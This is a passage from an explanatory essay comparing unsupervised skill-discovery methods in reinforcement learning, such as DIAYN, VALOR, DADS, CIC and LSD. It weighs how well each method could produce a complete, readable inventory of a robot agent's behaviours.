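| What the two skills do | Final state (VIC) | Each state separately (DIAYN) | Changes over the episode (VALOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend half the episode in different corridors, then the rest in the same room | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
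| Walk full laps of a circle in opposite directions, with only position observed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hold two different poses from start to finish | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two corridors are like the two ways a seeker can enter a shelter in hide-and-seek, on foot or riding a box. Unlike VIC, DIAYN and VALOR both provide an incentive to list the two routes separately.

VALOR still cannot detect a hop if the agent returns to its original state between two observations. An agent that starts upright can also get around the rule against poses by lying down, which produces one change before it goes still.

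Achiam and colleagues found that training with many codes from the beginning worked poorly for all three methods. They therefore start with a few and add more when the discriminator gives the right code a probability of about 0.86. Each time, the number of codes K rises to 1.5K + 1, rounded down, until it reaches a set maximum. Starting from 8 with a maximum of 64, K would rise to 13, 20, 31, 47 and then 64.

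"Variational Option Discovery Algorithms" calls the threshold "fairly arbitrary", but it can be read as a minimum effective number of skills. With K equally likely codes, the lower bound on the mutual information at the threshold is log K + log 0.86, so the effective number of skills is at least 0.86 K, or about 55 for 64 codes. The algorithm adds codes only when the discriminator can already tell most of the existing ones apart.

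### More codes, or more behaviours?

By this standard VALOR learned many skills. On the half cheetah it learned 64 codes much faster than when all 64 were present from the start. On a simulated robot hand it learned 64 within 2,000 rounds. For a point moving on a plane, Achiam and colleagues set the maximum at 1,024, and the agent learned hundreds. Progress was slower only on a complex humanoid, where it learned 40 after 15,000 rounds.

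These numbers come from the discriminator. To find out how different the skills would look to a person, Achiam and colleagues measured how far each robot travelled and how often the ant turned full circle. They measured 192 skills per method on each body, 64 from each of three runs. The cheetah and ant skills covered a good range of speeds and directions, but fairly few of the skills for a simulated swimmer went any meaningful distance. VIC, DIAYN and VALOR gave similar results, although DIAYN had a stronger tendency to learn skills that reach a fixed position and stay there.

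Adding codes gradually made no large or consistent difference to the variety of behaviour. Achiam and colleagues warn that the hundreds of skills in the point world may only be finer divisions of behaviour the agent had already learned. A more powerful discriminator makes this worse because it can tell skills apart by differences too small for a person to detect. The list can therefore grow a great deal while the behaviour stays the same, so VALOR's count can't show by itself that the list has no duplicates.

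The hand learned to point, to bring thumb and forefinger together, and to make what the paper calls "one common rude gesture", along with splayed positions that would hurt a person. Nobody had asked for the rude gesture, and a developer would want to know about this kind of behavior before customers see it.

Any large set of rewards might produce this much variety, in which case the discriminator adds nothing. Achiam and colleagues tried to test this by giving each code a random direction in state space and rewarding the agent for moving that way. In each training run with the cheetah, nearly all the skills moved it either forwards at one speed or backwards at another. The swimmer hardly moved, and the ant behaved differently each time it used the same skill. The random rewards were difficult to train with, so these results are only weak evidence that the discriminator helps.

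Two results in the same study count against treating a skill set as complete. When Achiam and colleagues fed the policy blends of two learned codes, the point and the ant moved along paths between the two originals, so the network could do things that weren't among its 64 entries. They also reran DIAYN with a different learning algorithm and got skills that involved less movement than those Eysenbach and colleagues had reported. Achiam and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two algorithms encourage randomness, but they had also changed the type of policy network, so the cause isn't certain. Whatever the cause, the same objective applied to much the same bodies gave a different list of skills.

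### DADS: entries that come with a prediction

Anyone who receives a list from DIAYN or VALOR gets a set of codes and a network that recognises them. To find out what code 17 does, they have to run it. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, reversed the task of the second network. Their method, DADS, trains it to predict the next state s′ from the current state s and the code z. The objective is

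I(s′;z|s) = H(s′|s) − H(s′|s,z)

H(s′|s) is large when the skills between them can take the agent from s to many different next states. H(s′|s,z) is small when knowing the skill is enough to predict which one it will be. Sharma and colleagues call the predicting network q(s′|s,z) the skill dynamics. The reward compares its prediction for the skill in use with its average prediction for L codes drawn at random:

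r = log q(s′|s,z) − log[(1/L) Σ q(s′|s,zᵢ)]

An agent on a grid might have four skills, one for each compass direction. Each skill moves the agent in its intended direction nine times in ten and otherwise in one of the other three at random. When the northern skill moves the agent north, the model assigns that step a probability of 0.9. The average probability over all four skills is 0.25, so the reward is log₂(0.9/0.25) = 1.85 bits. Including the wrong steps, the average reward is 1.37 bits per step. If all four skills moved the agent north instead, the two probabilities would be equal and the reward would be zero.

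Now suppose the northern skill picks a direction at random and the other skills stay the same. The northern skill's average reward falls to 0.17 bits. So DADS rewards skills that are both predictable and different from one another.

In each round, the program runs about ten skills to collect a batch of 2,000 steps for the ant or 4,000 for the humanoid. It trains the model to predict the transitions in the batch, uses the model to compute the rewards, and then updates the policy with soft actor-critic.

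An effective number of skills calculated from DADS rewards is less trustworthy than one from DIAYN because it could be too high. In DIAYN, a poor discriminator can only make the estimated mutual information too low. DADS also has to estimate p(s′|s), the chance of the next state when the skill is unknown, and any error in that estimate pushes the average reward up. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the result is no longer a proper lower bound on the mutual information.

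DADS also works with continuous codes. For the ant, Sharma and colleagues drew the code z from a square with coordinates between −1 and 1, so the number of skills was unlimited. The paths were far more varied than with 20 separate codes. Neighbouring points in the square gave similar directions of travel, and a single coloured picture of the square shows the direction each code sends the ant. This is much easier to take in than a long list of unrelated codes, at least for a reader interested in direction.

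### Reading and searching the list

Of the three methods, DADS makes skills the easiest for a person to understand, because it predicts their effects. "Code 17 moves the ant ten centimetres north per step" is a usable description, and running the skill once is enough to check it. Predictions can also be chained. If another code moves the ant east, the model can estimate where the ant will end up after thirty steps of each, without anyone running either skill.

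Sharma and colleagues used this chaining for planning. Given a reward for a new task, a planner proposes many short sequences of codes and uses the model to simulate where each would lead. It scores the sequences with the task reward and shifts its proposals towards those that scored well. After several rounds, the ant carries out the first code of the resulting plan for ten steps, and the planner starts again from the new state. For the harder task, where the ant earns a reward only for reaching the goal, the planner plans four codes ahead and holds each for 25 steps.

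The ant reached goals in this way without any further training. Sharma and colleagues compared DADS with a standard method that learns a model of individual actions, and DADS came closer to the goals on average, even when the other method had been trained on the test goal. The consistency of the skills helped. Repeated runs of a DADS skill followed similar paths, while those of a DIAYN skill spread out widely, although both methods had been set up to focus on the ant's position. A second policy that picked skills could steer the ant to its goals with the DADS skills but not with the DIAYN ones. Consistency matters in an inventory because each entry has to describe what will happen the next time somebody runs the skill.

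A planner also lets a reviewer search the list. The reviewer could write a reward for an outcome that worries them, such as the robot reaching a staircase, and look for a sequence of skills that leads to it. If the search finds a plan, running it is an easy way to confirm the result. Finding no plan is much weaker evidence that the robot can't do it, because the model may be wrong or the robot may have ways of getting there that aren't among its skills.

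DADS also makes its list easier to read partly by leaving out behaviours that are hard to predict and describe. Sharma and colleagues report that it discourages the half cheetah from flipping because it is hard to predict how the cheetah will land. DIAYN's list for the same kind of body includes flips. A reviewer with only the DADS list would see a cheetah that runs stably in both directions and might conclude that it never flips. Flips are a fair example of the behaviour that worries reviewers, because their outcome is hard to foresee.

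The DADS model predicts the next state as a mixture of up to four outcomes, each with a spread fixed in advance. It can predict that a skill may lead to one of several places, but it can't learn that one skill's result is more tightly controlled than another's.

### Twenty hours on a real robot

All of these skills were learned in simulation. Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, then ran DADS on D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints. The original version needed too much data for this because it discarded its data after each update. The new version stores past steps and reuses them, recomputing their rewards with the latest model. It also gives more weight to actions that the current policy is more likely to take than the policy that first took them was. On the simulated ant, the original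 needed 16 million steps, and the new version could do the same with about a quarter as many.

Two robots started in a walled area four metres square, and cameras tracked their positions. The experiment took three days, including 20 hours of training, and produced about 300,000 steps of data. The robots learned to stay upright in the first hour, then moved more or less at random for several hours. A regular gait appeared after five or six hours, and by about 16 hours the code reliably controlled the direction of travel. The robot ended up with a different gait for each of two directions. Sharma and colleagues think the safety harness and cables encouraged this by restricting the robot's movement in a way the simulation hadn't included.

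They then ran skills picked at random, which is a simple way to audit a list. Over 20 trials, the robot travelled an average of 2.17 metres in ten seconds and fell once (5 per cent). With so few trials, the true fall rate could be well under 1 per cent or as high as about 25 per cent. The planner also steered the robot to a marked box with no extra training.

This is evidence that a physical robot can learn a set of skills that people can run and whose effects they can partly predict. The predictions covered only the robot's position on the floor, so the model would make the same predictions for two gaits that cover the same ground, even though one might strain the motors much more. Training also needed people throughout to set fallen robots upright, tighten screws and replace motors.

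DIAYN, VALOR and DADS all start from an untrained network, so none of them meets the requirement that an inventory describe an existing agent.

Sharma and colleagues report that D'Kitty's list of skills was also unfinished. As the robots got better at walking, they ran into each other and into the edges of the area. The researchers removed one robot, enlarged the area as far as the room allowed and cut the episodes from 200 steps to 60, but episodes that short began to harm the training. They stopped because they had run out of space, although the reward was still rising and they expected that more training would have produced more skills.

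## The view that the objective is sound and training falls short of it

DIAYN's ant never learned to walk in a straight line, and D'Kitty was still improving when its training stopped. One explanation for such gaps is that mutual information is the right objective but training fails to maximise it. Some researchers who take this view blame exploration, because an agent can't list behaviour it never tries. Others blame the networks that estimate mutual information, because they can score new behaviour too low. If either group is right, better training will fill in the missing behaviour.

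### Why new states earn nothing

Gregor and colleagues had noticed in 2016 that an agent earns a low reward in states on which the discriminator has no training. Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, worked out how low. Suppose there are N equally likely skill codes and the discriminator is perfect for every state the agent has visited. The reward for code z in state s is then

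r(s,z) = log p(z|s) + log N

In a state that only one skill visits, p(z|s) is 1 and the reward is log N, the maximum. In a state that no skill has visited, p(z|s) can't be calculated from visits. Campos and colleagues assume that the discriminator then gives each of the N skills the same probability, 1/N, so the reward is log(1/N) + log N = 0. With ten skills, the agent receives 3.32 bits for staying in states where the discriminator already recognises the skill, and nothing for reaching a new state.

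DADS has the same problem. With N codes, its reward is

r(s,z) = log [p(s|z) / Σ p(s|zᵢ)] + log N

In a new state, these probabilities are all close to zero. If they all equal some tiny number ε, the fraction is ε/(Nε) = 1/N and the reward is again 0.

In new states, a real network sometimes favors one skill instead of spreading its guesses evenly. Campos and colleagues plotted a trained discriminator over a maze and found that it had divided the whole maze into one region per skill, including parts the agent had never entered. The agent could earn a skill's full reward anywhere in that skill's region, so it had no reason to go further after crossing the nearest border. The reward in new states is therefore sometimes lower than in familiar ones and sometimes the same, so the agent gains nothing by looking for them.

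### Ten skills in a maze

Campos and colleagues studied this using a point that moves around two-dimensional mazes, which avoids the difficulty of controlling a robot. The agent observes its position but not the walls, and each episode lasts 50 steps. They trained ten skills with each of two standard methods, a version of DIAYN without the randomness term and a simplified version of DADS. In a 10 × 10 maze with narrow passages, most of the skills went to different parts of the first room. A policy with random weights reached about the same area, so training had added almost nothing beyond sorting the random policy's behavior into ten groups.

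In a corridor 12 units long, the standard methods also learned completely different skills depending on whether the agent started near the left end or in the middle, although it had time to reach every part of the corridor from either place. A reviewer who compared the two lists of skills would wrongly conclude that the agents had different abilities.

The remedy that gives the paper its title, EDL for short, has three stages.

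1. Explore. The program collects a sample of states, ideally spread evenly over everything the agent can reach.
2. Discover. An autoencoder learns from this sample. One of its networks assigns each state to one of N codes, and the other reconstructs a typical state from each code. Every code now stands for a region, although no skills exist yet.
3. Learn. The policy trains to reach the region that belongs to its code, with the reward log q(s|z), where q comes from the reconstructing network.

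The sample of states stays fixed while the skills train, so the agent can no longer shrink the set of states that count by staying near the start. The reward stays fixed too, whereas DIAYN's reward changes as the discriminator learns.

The EDL skills spread over an entire 5 × 5 maze, including the right-hand side, which the standard methods never reached. For this maze, the sample came from State Marginal Matching, an exploration method that trains policies to visit all states equally often. In the corridor, EDL learned nearly the same skills from either starting point.

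State Marginal Matching failed in the 10 × 10 maze with narrow passages. Campos and colleagues attribute this to known weaknesses of exploration bonuses, which can leave an agent unable to return to a promising area. They replaced the exploration stage with an oracle, a program that supplies valid positions from all over the maze. EDL then learned skills that covered the maze, with help from an additional algorithm because the reward measured straight-line distance and agents tended to get stuck behind walls. The oracle already contained the list of places the agent could reach, and EDL added a way to get to them. No such oracle exists for an agent whose possible behaviour is unknown, so the list can only be as complete as the exploration.

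An alternative is to explore outwards from skills that already work. *Direct then Diffuse* (Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2021) introduces UPSIDE, a method that trains policies to travel to a region and then spread out around it. The travelling parts join end to end in a growing tree, so the agent can start exploring from the edge of what it has already covered. UPSIDE still builds on mutual information.

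### A bonus for disagreement

In *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) kept exploration and skill learning together and changed the reward. They point out that the usual reward is low whenever the discriminator is unsure, which can happen for two reasons. Two skills may end in the same place, in which case the low reward is right. Or the discriminator may have too little data about a place, in which case the agent only needs to go there more often.

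To tell the cases apart, Strouse and colleagues train several discriminators that start from different random weights. The agent receives a bonus where their predictions disagree:

bonus = H[(1/M) Σ qᵢ(z|s)] − (1/M) Σ H[qᵢ(z|s)]

Here M is the number of discriminators. The formula takes the entropy of their average prediction and subtracts the average of their separate entropies. The bonus is never negative, and it is zero when all the predictions are the same. They call it DISDAIN, for "discriminator disagreement intrinsic reward". The agent's total reward is the usual one, calculated from the average prediction, plus the bonus times a weight. This example has two codes and two discriminators:

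| State | Probability each discriminator gives code 1 | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Bonus (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, mostly visited under code 1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Familiar, visited equally under both codes | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in both the state that the two skills share and the new state, so the usual reward is 0 and only the bonus differs. As the agent returns to the new state, the discriminators learn from the same data, their predictions begin to agree, and the bonus shrinks.

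Strouse and colleagues first tested this in a grid with four rooms and 104 squares. The agent can reach all but one square in the 20 steps of an episode, so at most 103 distinct skills are possible. They gave the agent 128 skill codes. Without a bonus, agents never exceeded 30 effective skills and barely left the first room. With the DISDAIN bonus, they learned about three times as many, and the best runs reached about 90. A simpler bonus, based on how often skills had ended in each square, worked about as well. Training several discriminators without adding the bonus helped only a little.

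This is the best evidence that exploration was the problem, because the count tripled while the objective stayed the same. A count of 90 doesn't mean that the agent missed 13 squares, since unreliable skills also lower the count. In the run that Strouse and colleagues illustrate, the agent reached nearly every square. But their averages come from the best ten of 20 runs for each method. Someone with a single run in an unfamiliar environment, where the true maximum is unknown, can't tell whether that run was a good one.

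The gains were smaller in 57 Atari games, where the agent learned from the screen image with 64 codes. DISDAIN raised the effective number of skills in 52 of the games, but by more than five skills in only 18 and by more than ten in only six. Random network distillation, a widely used novelty bonus, raised the number in 28 games, about as many as expected by chance, and did harm when weighted heavily. Strouse and colleagues think this is because it was designed for fixed task rewards, while the reward in skill discovery keeps changing.

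DISDAIN's bonus depends on the state but not on which skill is running. Once one skill has visited a new room often enough for the discriminators to agree, the bonus disappears there for every other skill too. The discriminators associate the room with that skill, so the others earn a low reward for entering.

### Contrastive Intrinsic Control

Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) argued in *CIC* that the problem is how existing methods estimate mutual information, "rather than the objective itself". They also showed that earlier tests had made exploration look easier than it is. They ran DIAYN in two hopper simulations. In the one Eysenbach and colleagues had used, the episode ends when the robot loses its balance. In the other, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, even if the robot falls. DIAYN did well on the benchmark's own task in the first simulation but scored close to zero in the second.

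They also trained an agent whose only reward was one point for every step. In the original simulation it did better than DIAYN, presumably because an agent that stays upright collects more points. DIAYN's reward is positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, so it also favours long episodes. Some of the balancing and hopping that DIAYN seemed to discover therefore probably came from the human-written rule for ending an episode.

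VIC and DIAYN start from the form H(Z) − H(Z|S). Laskin and colleagues object that using many codes doesn't guarantee varied behaviour unless there are enough codes for all the behaviours. If there are too few, one code has to stand for several behaviours. Their method, Contrastive Intrinsic Control or CIC, uses the other form and applies it to τ, a pair of successive states:

I(τ;z) = H(τ) − H(τ|z)

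To estimate H(τ), a network turns each pair of states into a point in a learned space, and the program measures how far each point is from its nearest neighbours. Large distances mean that the agent's behaviour is spread out. For H(τ|z), the program takes a batch of N pairs with the codes that produced them, and trains networks to match each code to its own pair. If f is the similarity score these networks give, the resulting bound is

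I(τ;z) ≥ E[f(τ,z) − log (1/N) Σ exp f(τⱼ,z)]

CIC's codes are vectors of 64 numbers, while DADS used at most five. With codes of fewer than ten numbers, CIC worked no better than the older methods.

The estimate also can't exceed log N, where N is the number of pairs in the batch, because one of the terms in the sum belongs to the correct pair. With a batch of 1,000 pairs, it can't show more than 1,000 effective skills, even if the agent has more.

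The version of CIC that worked best rewards the agent using only the estimate of H(τ), not the full mutual information. Laskin and colleagues compared four intrinsic rewards, and this one had the highest average score on later tasks, 0.78 against 0.62 when they added the discriminator. They therefore use the matching networks only to shape the space in which the program measures distances. This shaping is still essential, since the agent's behaviour collapsed without it.

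But the agent is not directly rewarded for making its codes recognisable, so CIC's success is weak evidence about whether mutual information is the right objective. Laskin and colleagues could pick out codes that produced clear balancing, walking or flipping, but they describe most of the skills as fairly chaotic, which makes those skills poor entries in an inventory.

### A discriminator for each candidate policy

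By 2025, many researchers had added exploration bonuses to mutual information or replaced it altogether. In *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) argue that these researchers gave up on mutual information too early. They blame the training method, which alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy. The discriminator learns to recognise the skills of the current policy, and training then uses it to judge changes to that policy. Its estimate of mutual information may be accurate for the current policy but far too low for a different one.

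For example, suppose a robot in a doorway goes to room A under code 1 and to room B under code 2, and the discriminator gives the matching code a probability of 0.9 in each room. A policy that swapped the rooms would be just as varied, with 1 bit of mutual information, but the old discriminator would score it at log₂ 0.1 + 1 = −2.32 bits. Swapping rooms is pointless, but the same error would lower the score of a policy that reassigned several codes to make use of a newly found room.

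*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) describes another way for training to stall. If all behaviours earn about the same reward, the policy hardly changes. The discriminator then has little new to learn, and the rewards stay as they were.

Levy and colleagues give the discriminator the policy's weights as an extra input and train it on each candidate policy before scoring that policy. According to *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024), an earlier algorithm that used this idea was the first to learn large skill sets from random, high-dimensional observations. In the 2025 version, one network outputs all of a policy's weights at once, and its reward is that policy's estimated mutual information. A policy can have thousands of weights, so Levy and colleagues vary one at a time, with a separate discriminator for each.

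They report the results in nats. The table converts their averages to effective numbers of skills and includes a version of their method in which the discriminator doesn't receive the policy's weights.

| Environment | Full method | Without the policy's weights | VIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square room, agent observes its position | 2,980 | 60 | 60 |
| Same room, with two random numbers added to the observation | 2,000 | 37 | 81 |
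| Square room, seen as an image | 300 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Same image with a noisy background | 110 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Two crossing hallways, seen as an image | 90 | 7 | 1.6 |
| Room with an object to push, seen as an image | 600 | 16 | 0.9 |

DIAYN scored below 1 in all six environments. The most recent competing method, Contrastive Successor Features (2025), never scored above about 1.3. True mutual information can't give a number below 1, so DIAYN's scores show that the bound was loose, not that the agents had learned nothing. Removing the policy's weights from the discriminator's input cut the count by a factor of 12 to 55. Some of that drop may also come from measurement, because a looser bound undercounts skills.

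The full method's numbers are lower bounds, so it did learn many distinguishable skills. But the set-up removed most of the exploration problem. The agent could start almost anywhere, so it never had to find its way out of a first room. Each skill lasted only seven steps, and the method assumes that the agent already has a model of how its actions change the world. Each of the 2,980 skills in the square room consists of reaching a small patch of floor, and a person would probably summarise them all as "can move to any point nearby". Levy and colleagues kept to small environments partly because the method needs more computation as the number of weights rises.

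*Relative Variational Intrinsic Control* (2020) reports that two methods trained stably with only part of a proper lower bound, and suggests that a proper one isn't necessary. That may well be true for learning useful skills. But a loose bound is a problem for an inventory even if training succeeds, because it makes the count too low by an unknown amount.

### Separate regions and fresh labels

Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, push each skill away from the regions that other skills occupy. Their method, SD3, estimates d_z(s), the share of its time that skill z spends in state s. The reward is

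r(s,z) = log { λ d_z(s) / [λ d_z(s) p(z) + Σ d_z′(s) p(z′)] }

where the sum covers all the other skills z′. When λ is 1, the average reward is exactly the mutual information I(S;Z). When λ is larger, the average can be higher than the mutual information by up to log λ, so an effective number of skills calculated from it could be up to λ times too high.

Xiao and colleagues raise λ to reduce the pressure on skills to separate, which can drive each skill into a single state of its own when it is too strong. Two skills that visit exactly the same states earn 0 bits when λ is 1 and 0.42 bits when λ is 2. Two skills that never overlap earn 1 bit in both cases, so the gain from separating falls from 1 bit to 0.58.

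A separate reward encourages each skill to widen its region. In a world with a finite number of states, this reward is roughly proportional to 1/N(s,z), where N(s,z) is the number of times skill z has visited state s. Because each skill has its own counts, a room that one skill has explored thoroughly is still new to the others. This isn't true of DISDAIN's bonus, which all skills share.

Xiao and colleagues trained ten skills with each of four methods in a maze for 250,000 steps. The DIAYN and DADS skills were easy to tell apart but never reached the far side. The CIC skills covered the whole maze, but their paths were thoroughly mixed up. SD3's skills reached the point furthest from the start and stayed distinct. This result depended on the weight of the exploration reward. With a weight of 0.02 or less, the skills left part of the maze unexplored, and at 0.08 their end points scattered.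 The researchers could tell that 0.04 was about right because they could see the whole maze.

SD3 also provides some evidence against the view that the objective is sound. On a simulated four-legged robot, it performed poorly when λ was 1, where its main reward is plain mutual information, and much better when λ was 1.5 or higher. Exploration and estimation were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from changing the objective. When Xiao and colleagues added random noise during skill training, SD3 kept 86 per cent of its usual performance on later tasks, compared with 72 per cent for CIC.

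Old data can also hold training back. Many methods store past episodes with their codes and reuse them, but the meaning of a code changes during training. Code 7 may have made a robot turn left in an early episode and make it walk forwards now. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* calls this semantic drift and argues that reusing data more often makes it worse. Its method, GenDa, gives each stored episode a new code:

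z = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) / ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖

Here φ is a network that maps states to a learned space, and s₀ and s_T are the episode's first and last states. The new code is the direction from φ(s₀) to φ(s_T), computed with the latest version of the network. An additional term keeps the codes spread out, because otherwise the network could assign nearly the same direction to every episode.

Across four runs per environment, GenDa covered more states or tasks than any of the four methods it was compared with, including DIAYN and CIC. It also learned coherent skills for a simulated dog and fish, where the others failed. GenDa takes its basic reward from METRA, which rewards distance travelled in the learned space, so these gains don't show that mutual information is the right objective. But drifting codes can affect any method that stores them, so some gaps in the skill sets of older methods may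 come from how those methods reused data.

*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* also found that METRA's skills depended on where the agent started. The agent always started from the same point in training, and when the researchers moved that point, the same codes produced different paths. GenDa reduces this dependence by withholding most information about overall position from the policy. An inventory entry checked in one place may therefore be wrong a short distance away.

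### What better exploration cannot repair

With ten codes, mutual information can't exceed log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. In the maze with narrow passages, ten skills that go to ten separate parts of the first room already come close to this limit, falling slightly short because their paths overlap near the start. Reaching the rest of the maze would add almost nothing to the mutual information. The standard methods that Campos and colleagues tested may therefore have come close to maximising their objective. EDL covered the maze because it also required the skills to account together for the whole of a fixed sample of states, which maximising mutual information doesn't require.

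The four-room grid was different because it had 128 codes for 103 reachable squares, so the count could keep rising only if the agent found new squares. A robot whose joints move through a continuous range has far more distinguishable states than any practical number of separate codes could cover.

*Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) illustrates the problem with four skills in a grid maze that each cover a single square. Their mutual information is 2 bits, the maximum for four skills. Four skills that each covered a different quarter of the maze would also score 2 bits. Better exploration would show the agent the rest of the maze, and a better estimate of mutual information would still be 2 bits for both sets, but neither would give the agent a reason to learn the skills that cover more ground. By the same measure, a robot that holds fifty different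 poses scores as high as one with fifty different gaits.

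## The view that being distinguishable is the wrong test

Suppose a legged robot has eight skill codes, all equally likely. After one training run, the codes make it stand at eight points on a small ring, each a centimetre from the next. After another, they make it walk to eight points on a large ring, each ten metres from the next. If the discriminator can always identify the code from where the robot ends up, the mutual information is log₂ 8 − 0 = 3 bits in both cases, so both sets count as eight effective skills.

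Some researchers conclude that better exploration and better estimates can't fix skill discovery, because the objective rewards the wrong thing. They still want skills to differ, but they also want the reward to depend on the size of the difference.

### Why a centimetre counts as much as ten metres

The large ring is the small one enlarged a thousand times, and mutual information doesn't change under enlargement. It's the average of a ratio of two probabilities:

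I(S;Z) = E[log (p(s|z) / p(s))]

Enlarging the floor plan a thousandfold in each direction spreads the same probability over a million times the area. This divides both p(s|z) and p(s) by a million, so their ratio stays the same. The same is true of any invertible function f, meaning any relabelling that gives each state a different label, so I(f(S);Z) = I(S;Z).

The calculation enlarges the robot's wobble along with its movements, which doesn't happen in reality. If the robot sways by several centimetres while standing, its eight poses overlap and the mutual information is less than 3 bits. Mutual information therefore increases with distance until the skills can be told apart despite the noise. In a simulator with exact sensor readings, a tiny movement is enough to separate them. Beyond this point the reward, log q(z|s) − log p(z), is at its maximum of 3 bits, and walking further adds nothing.

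Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, argue that training settles on whichever maximum of the objective is easiest to reach. Holding a pose is easier than walking and more predictable, which helps the discriminator. They trained DIAYN and DADS on the simulated ant with codes of two continuous numbers, and let the discriminator or prediction model use the whole state. The ant learned to take up postures on the spot. These are static skills, which differ only in how the agent holds a pose or stays in place.

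Two results are hard to explain by poor exploration. On the ant and the half cheetah, the average difference between the first and last state of an episode was smaller after DIAYN or DADS training than under a random policy. Failing to discover walking might explain why a trained agent moves no further than a random one, but not why it moves less. In the other result, a second policy picked among eight cheetah skills to get over hurdles. With DIAYN and DADS skills, its scores were lower when the skills had been trained for 2 million episodes than when they had been trained for 500,000. If the objective were sound and training merely fell short of it, more training should have helped.

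Eysenbach and colleagues had seen DIAYN produce cheetahs that run and ants that walk in arcs. The two studies used different numbers and types of codes and different episode lengths, so the objective strongly tends to produce static skills but does not always do so.

### Rewarding distance travelled

Park and colleagues derived their alternative from the objective of Variational Intrinsic Control. Let φ be a network that maps each state to a point in a learned space with as many dimensions as the code z. If the discriminator is a normal distribution centred on the agent's displacement in that space, then, apart from constants,

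log q(z|s₀,s_T) = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz − ½‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖²

The first term is large when the agent moves in the direction that the code specifies, and the second penalises long displacements. Together they are maximised when the displacement equals z. Because φ can stretch a centimetre of real movement to any length, the agent needs to move only a centimetre to achieve this.

The new method, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery or LSD, drops the penalty and forbids the stretching:

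maximise E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

A Lipschitz constraint limits how fast a function may change. Here, the agent can move ten units in the learned space only if its state changes by at least ten units. In the ring example, the points ten metres apart lie about 13 metres from the centre, where the robot starts. With codes of length 1, the highest possible average reward is 13 for the walks and 0.013 for the poses.

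At each step the agent receives a reward of (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, and these rewards add up to the total for the episode. VALOR's discriminator also used changes of state, but only to recognise the code, so a longer movement brought no more reward than a short one.

This objective requires skills to differ only if the codes average to zero. Suppose each code is a list of zeros with a single 1. All the skills could then go to the same distant place, and φ could represent the distance in one coordinate. The agent would receive the full distance as reward under one code and nothing under the others, without learning any variety. Park and colleagues therefore replace the zeros with −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of codes. Going to the same place now yields zero reward on average, because the negative rewards under the other codes cancel the positive one.

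"Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery" compared LSD with six earlier methods on the ant and a simulated humanoid, using eight runs for each. Coverage was the number of one-unit-wide floor squares touched in 200 episodes. LSD covered the most ground on both bodies, even more than versions of DIAYN and DADS whose second network received only the robot's position, which forces the skills to differ in where they go. On the ant, LSD's skills ran far from the start in almost every direction. In separate tests of each part of the reward, adding the Lipschitz constraint to DIAYN without changing its reward did not make the ant travel far.

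In a simpler test, the researchers train an agent to move a point on an empty plane in episodes of ten steps. They then pick a random goal within a certain range and use the trained networks to choose codes, with no further training. The table shows the share of goals the point reached within 100 steps.

| Goals up to this far along each axis | LSD | DIAYN, varied starts | DIAYN, one fixed start |
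|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

An LSD code stands for a direction, which the agent can follow from anywhere, while a DIAYN code stands for a place. "Heads north-east" is a more useful inventory entry than "goes to this spot" if it is true wherever the agent starts. The point agent's policy is simple enough for that, but METRA's skills on a body that is harder to control changed when the starting position moved.

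The behaviours LSD found depended heavily on the type of code. With continuous codes, it mostly learned ways of travelling, even when the ant's codes had three, four or five numbers instead of two. Some of these longer codes sent the ant in the same direction as each other. With 16 discrete codes, the ant learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, three poses and two flips. The body, the environment and the principle of the reward were the same, so a reviewer who saw only the list from continuous codes would not know that this ant can flip.

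### Objects are harder to move than arms

LSD adds up changes across all dimensions of the state, so the list of skills it produces depends on the units. A joint angle recorded in degrees counts for much more than the same angle in radians. In the locomotion tests, Park and colleagues reduced this problem by scaling each dimension according to how much it varies under a random policy.

Scaling doesn't determine which changes matter. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested LSD and DIAYN on a simulated robot arm that can push an object across a table. Both methods learned to move the gripper and ignored the object. Because the gripper and the object share the same space, moving the gripper ten centimetres earns as much reward as pushing the object ten centimetres, and it's much easier.

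Their method, CSD, gives a higher value to changes that the agent's current skills rarely produce. A second network predicts the next state as a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s), which describes how much each part of the state usually varies. The reward has the same form as LSD's, and the constraint becomes

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s))

For a single dimension, the right-hand side is the squared difference from the expected value, divided by the usual variance. Suppose the gripper's position typically varies by 5 centimetres in a step and the object's by 0.5. If the gripper moves 5 centimetres further than expected, the distance is (5/5)² = 1, whereas for the object it would be (5/0.5)² = 100. As the agent gets better at pushing the object, the object's usual variation grows and the distance shrinks, so the reward shifts to movements that are still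 rare.

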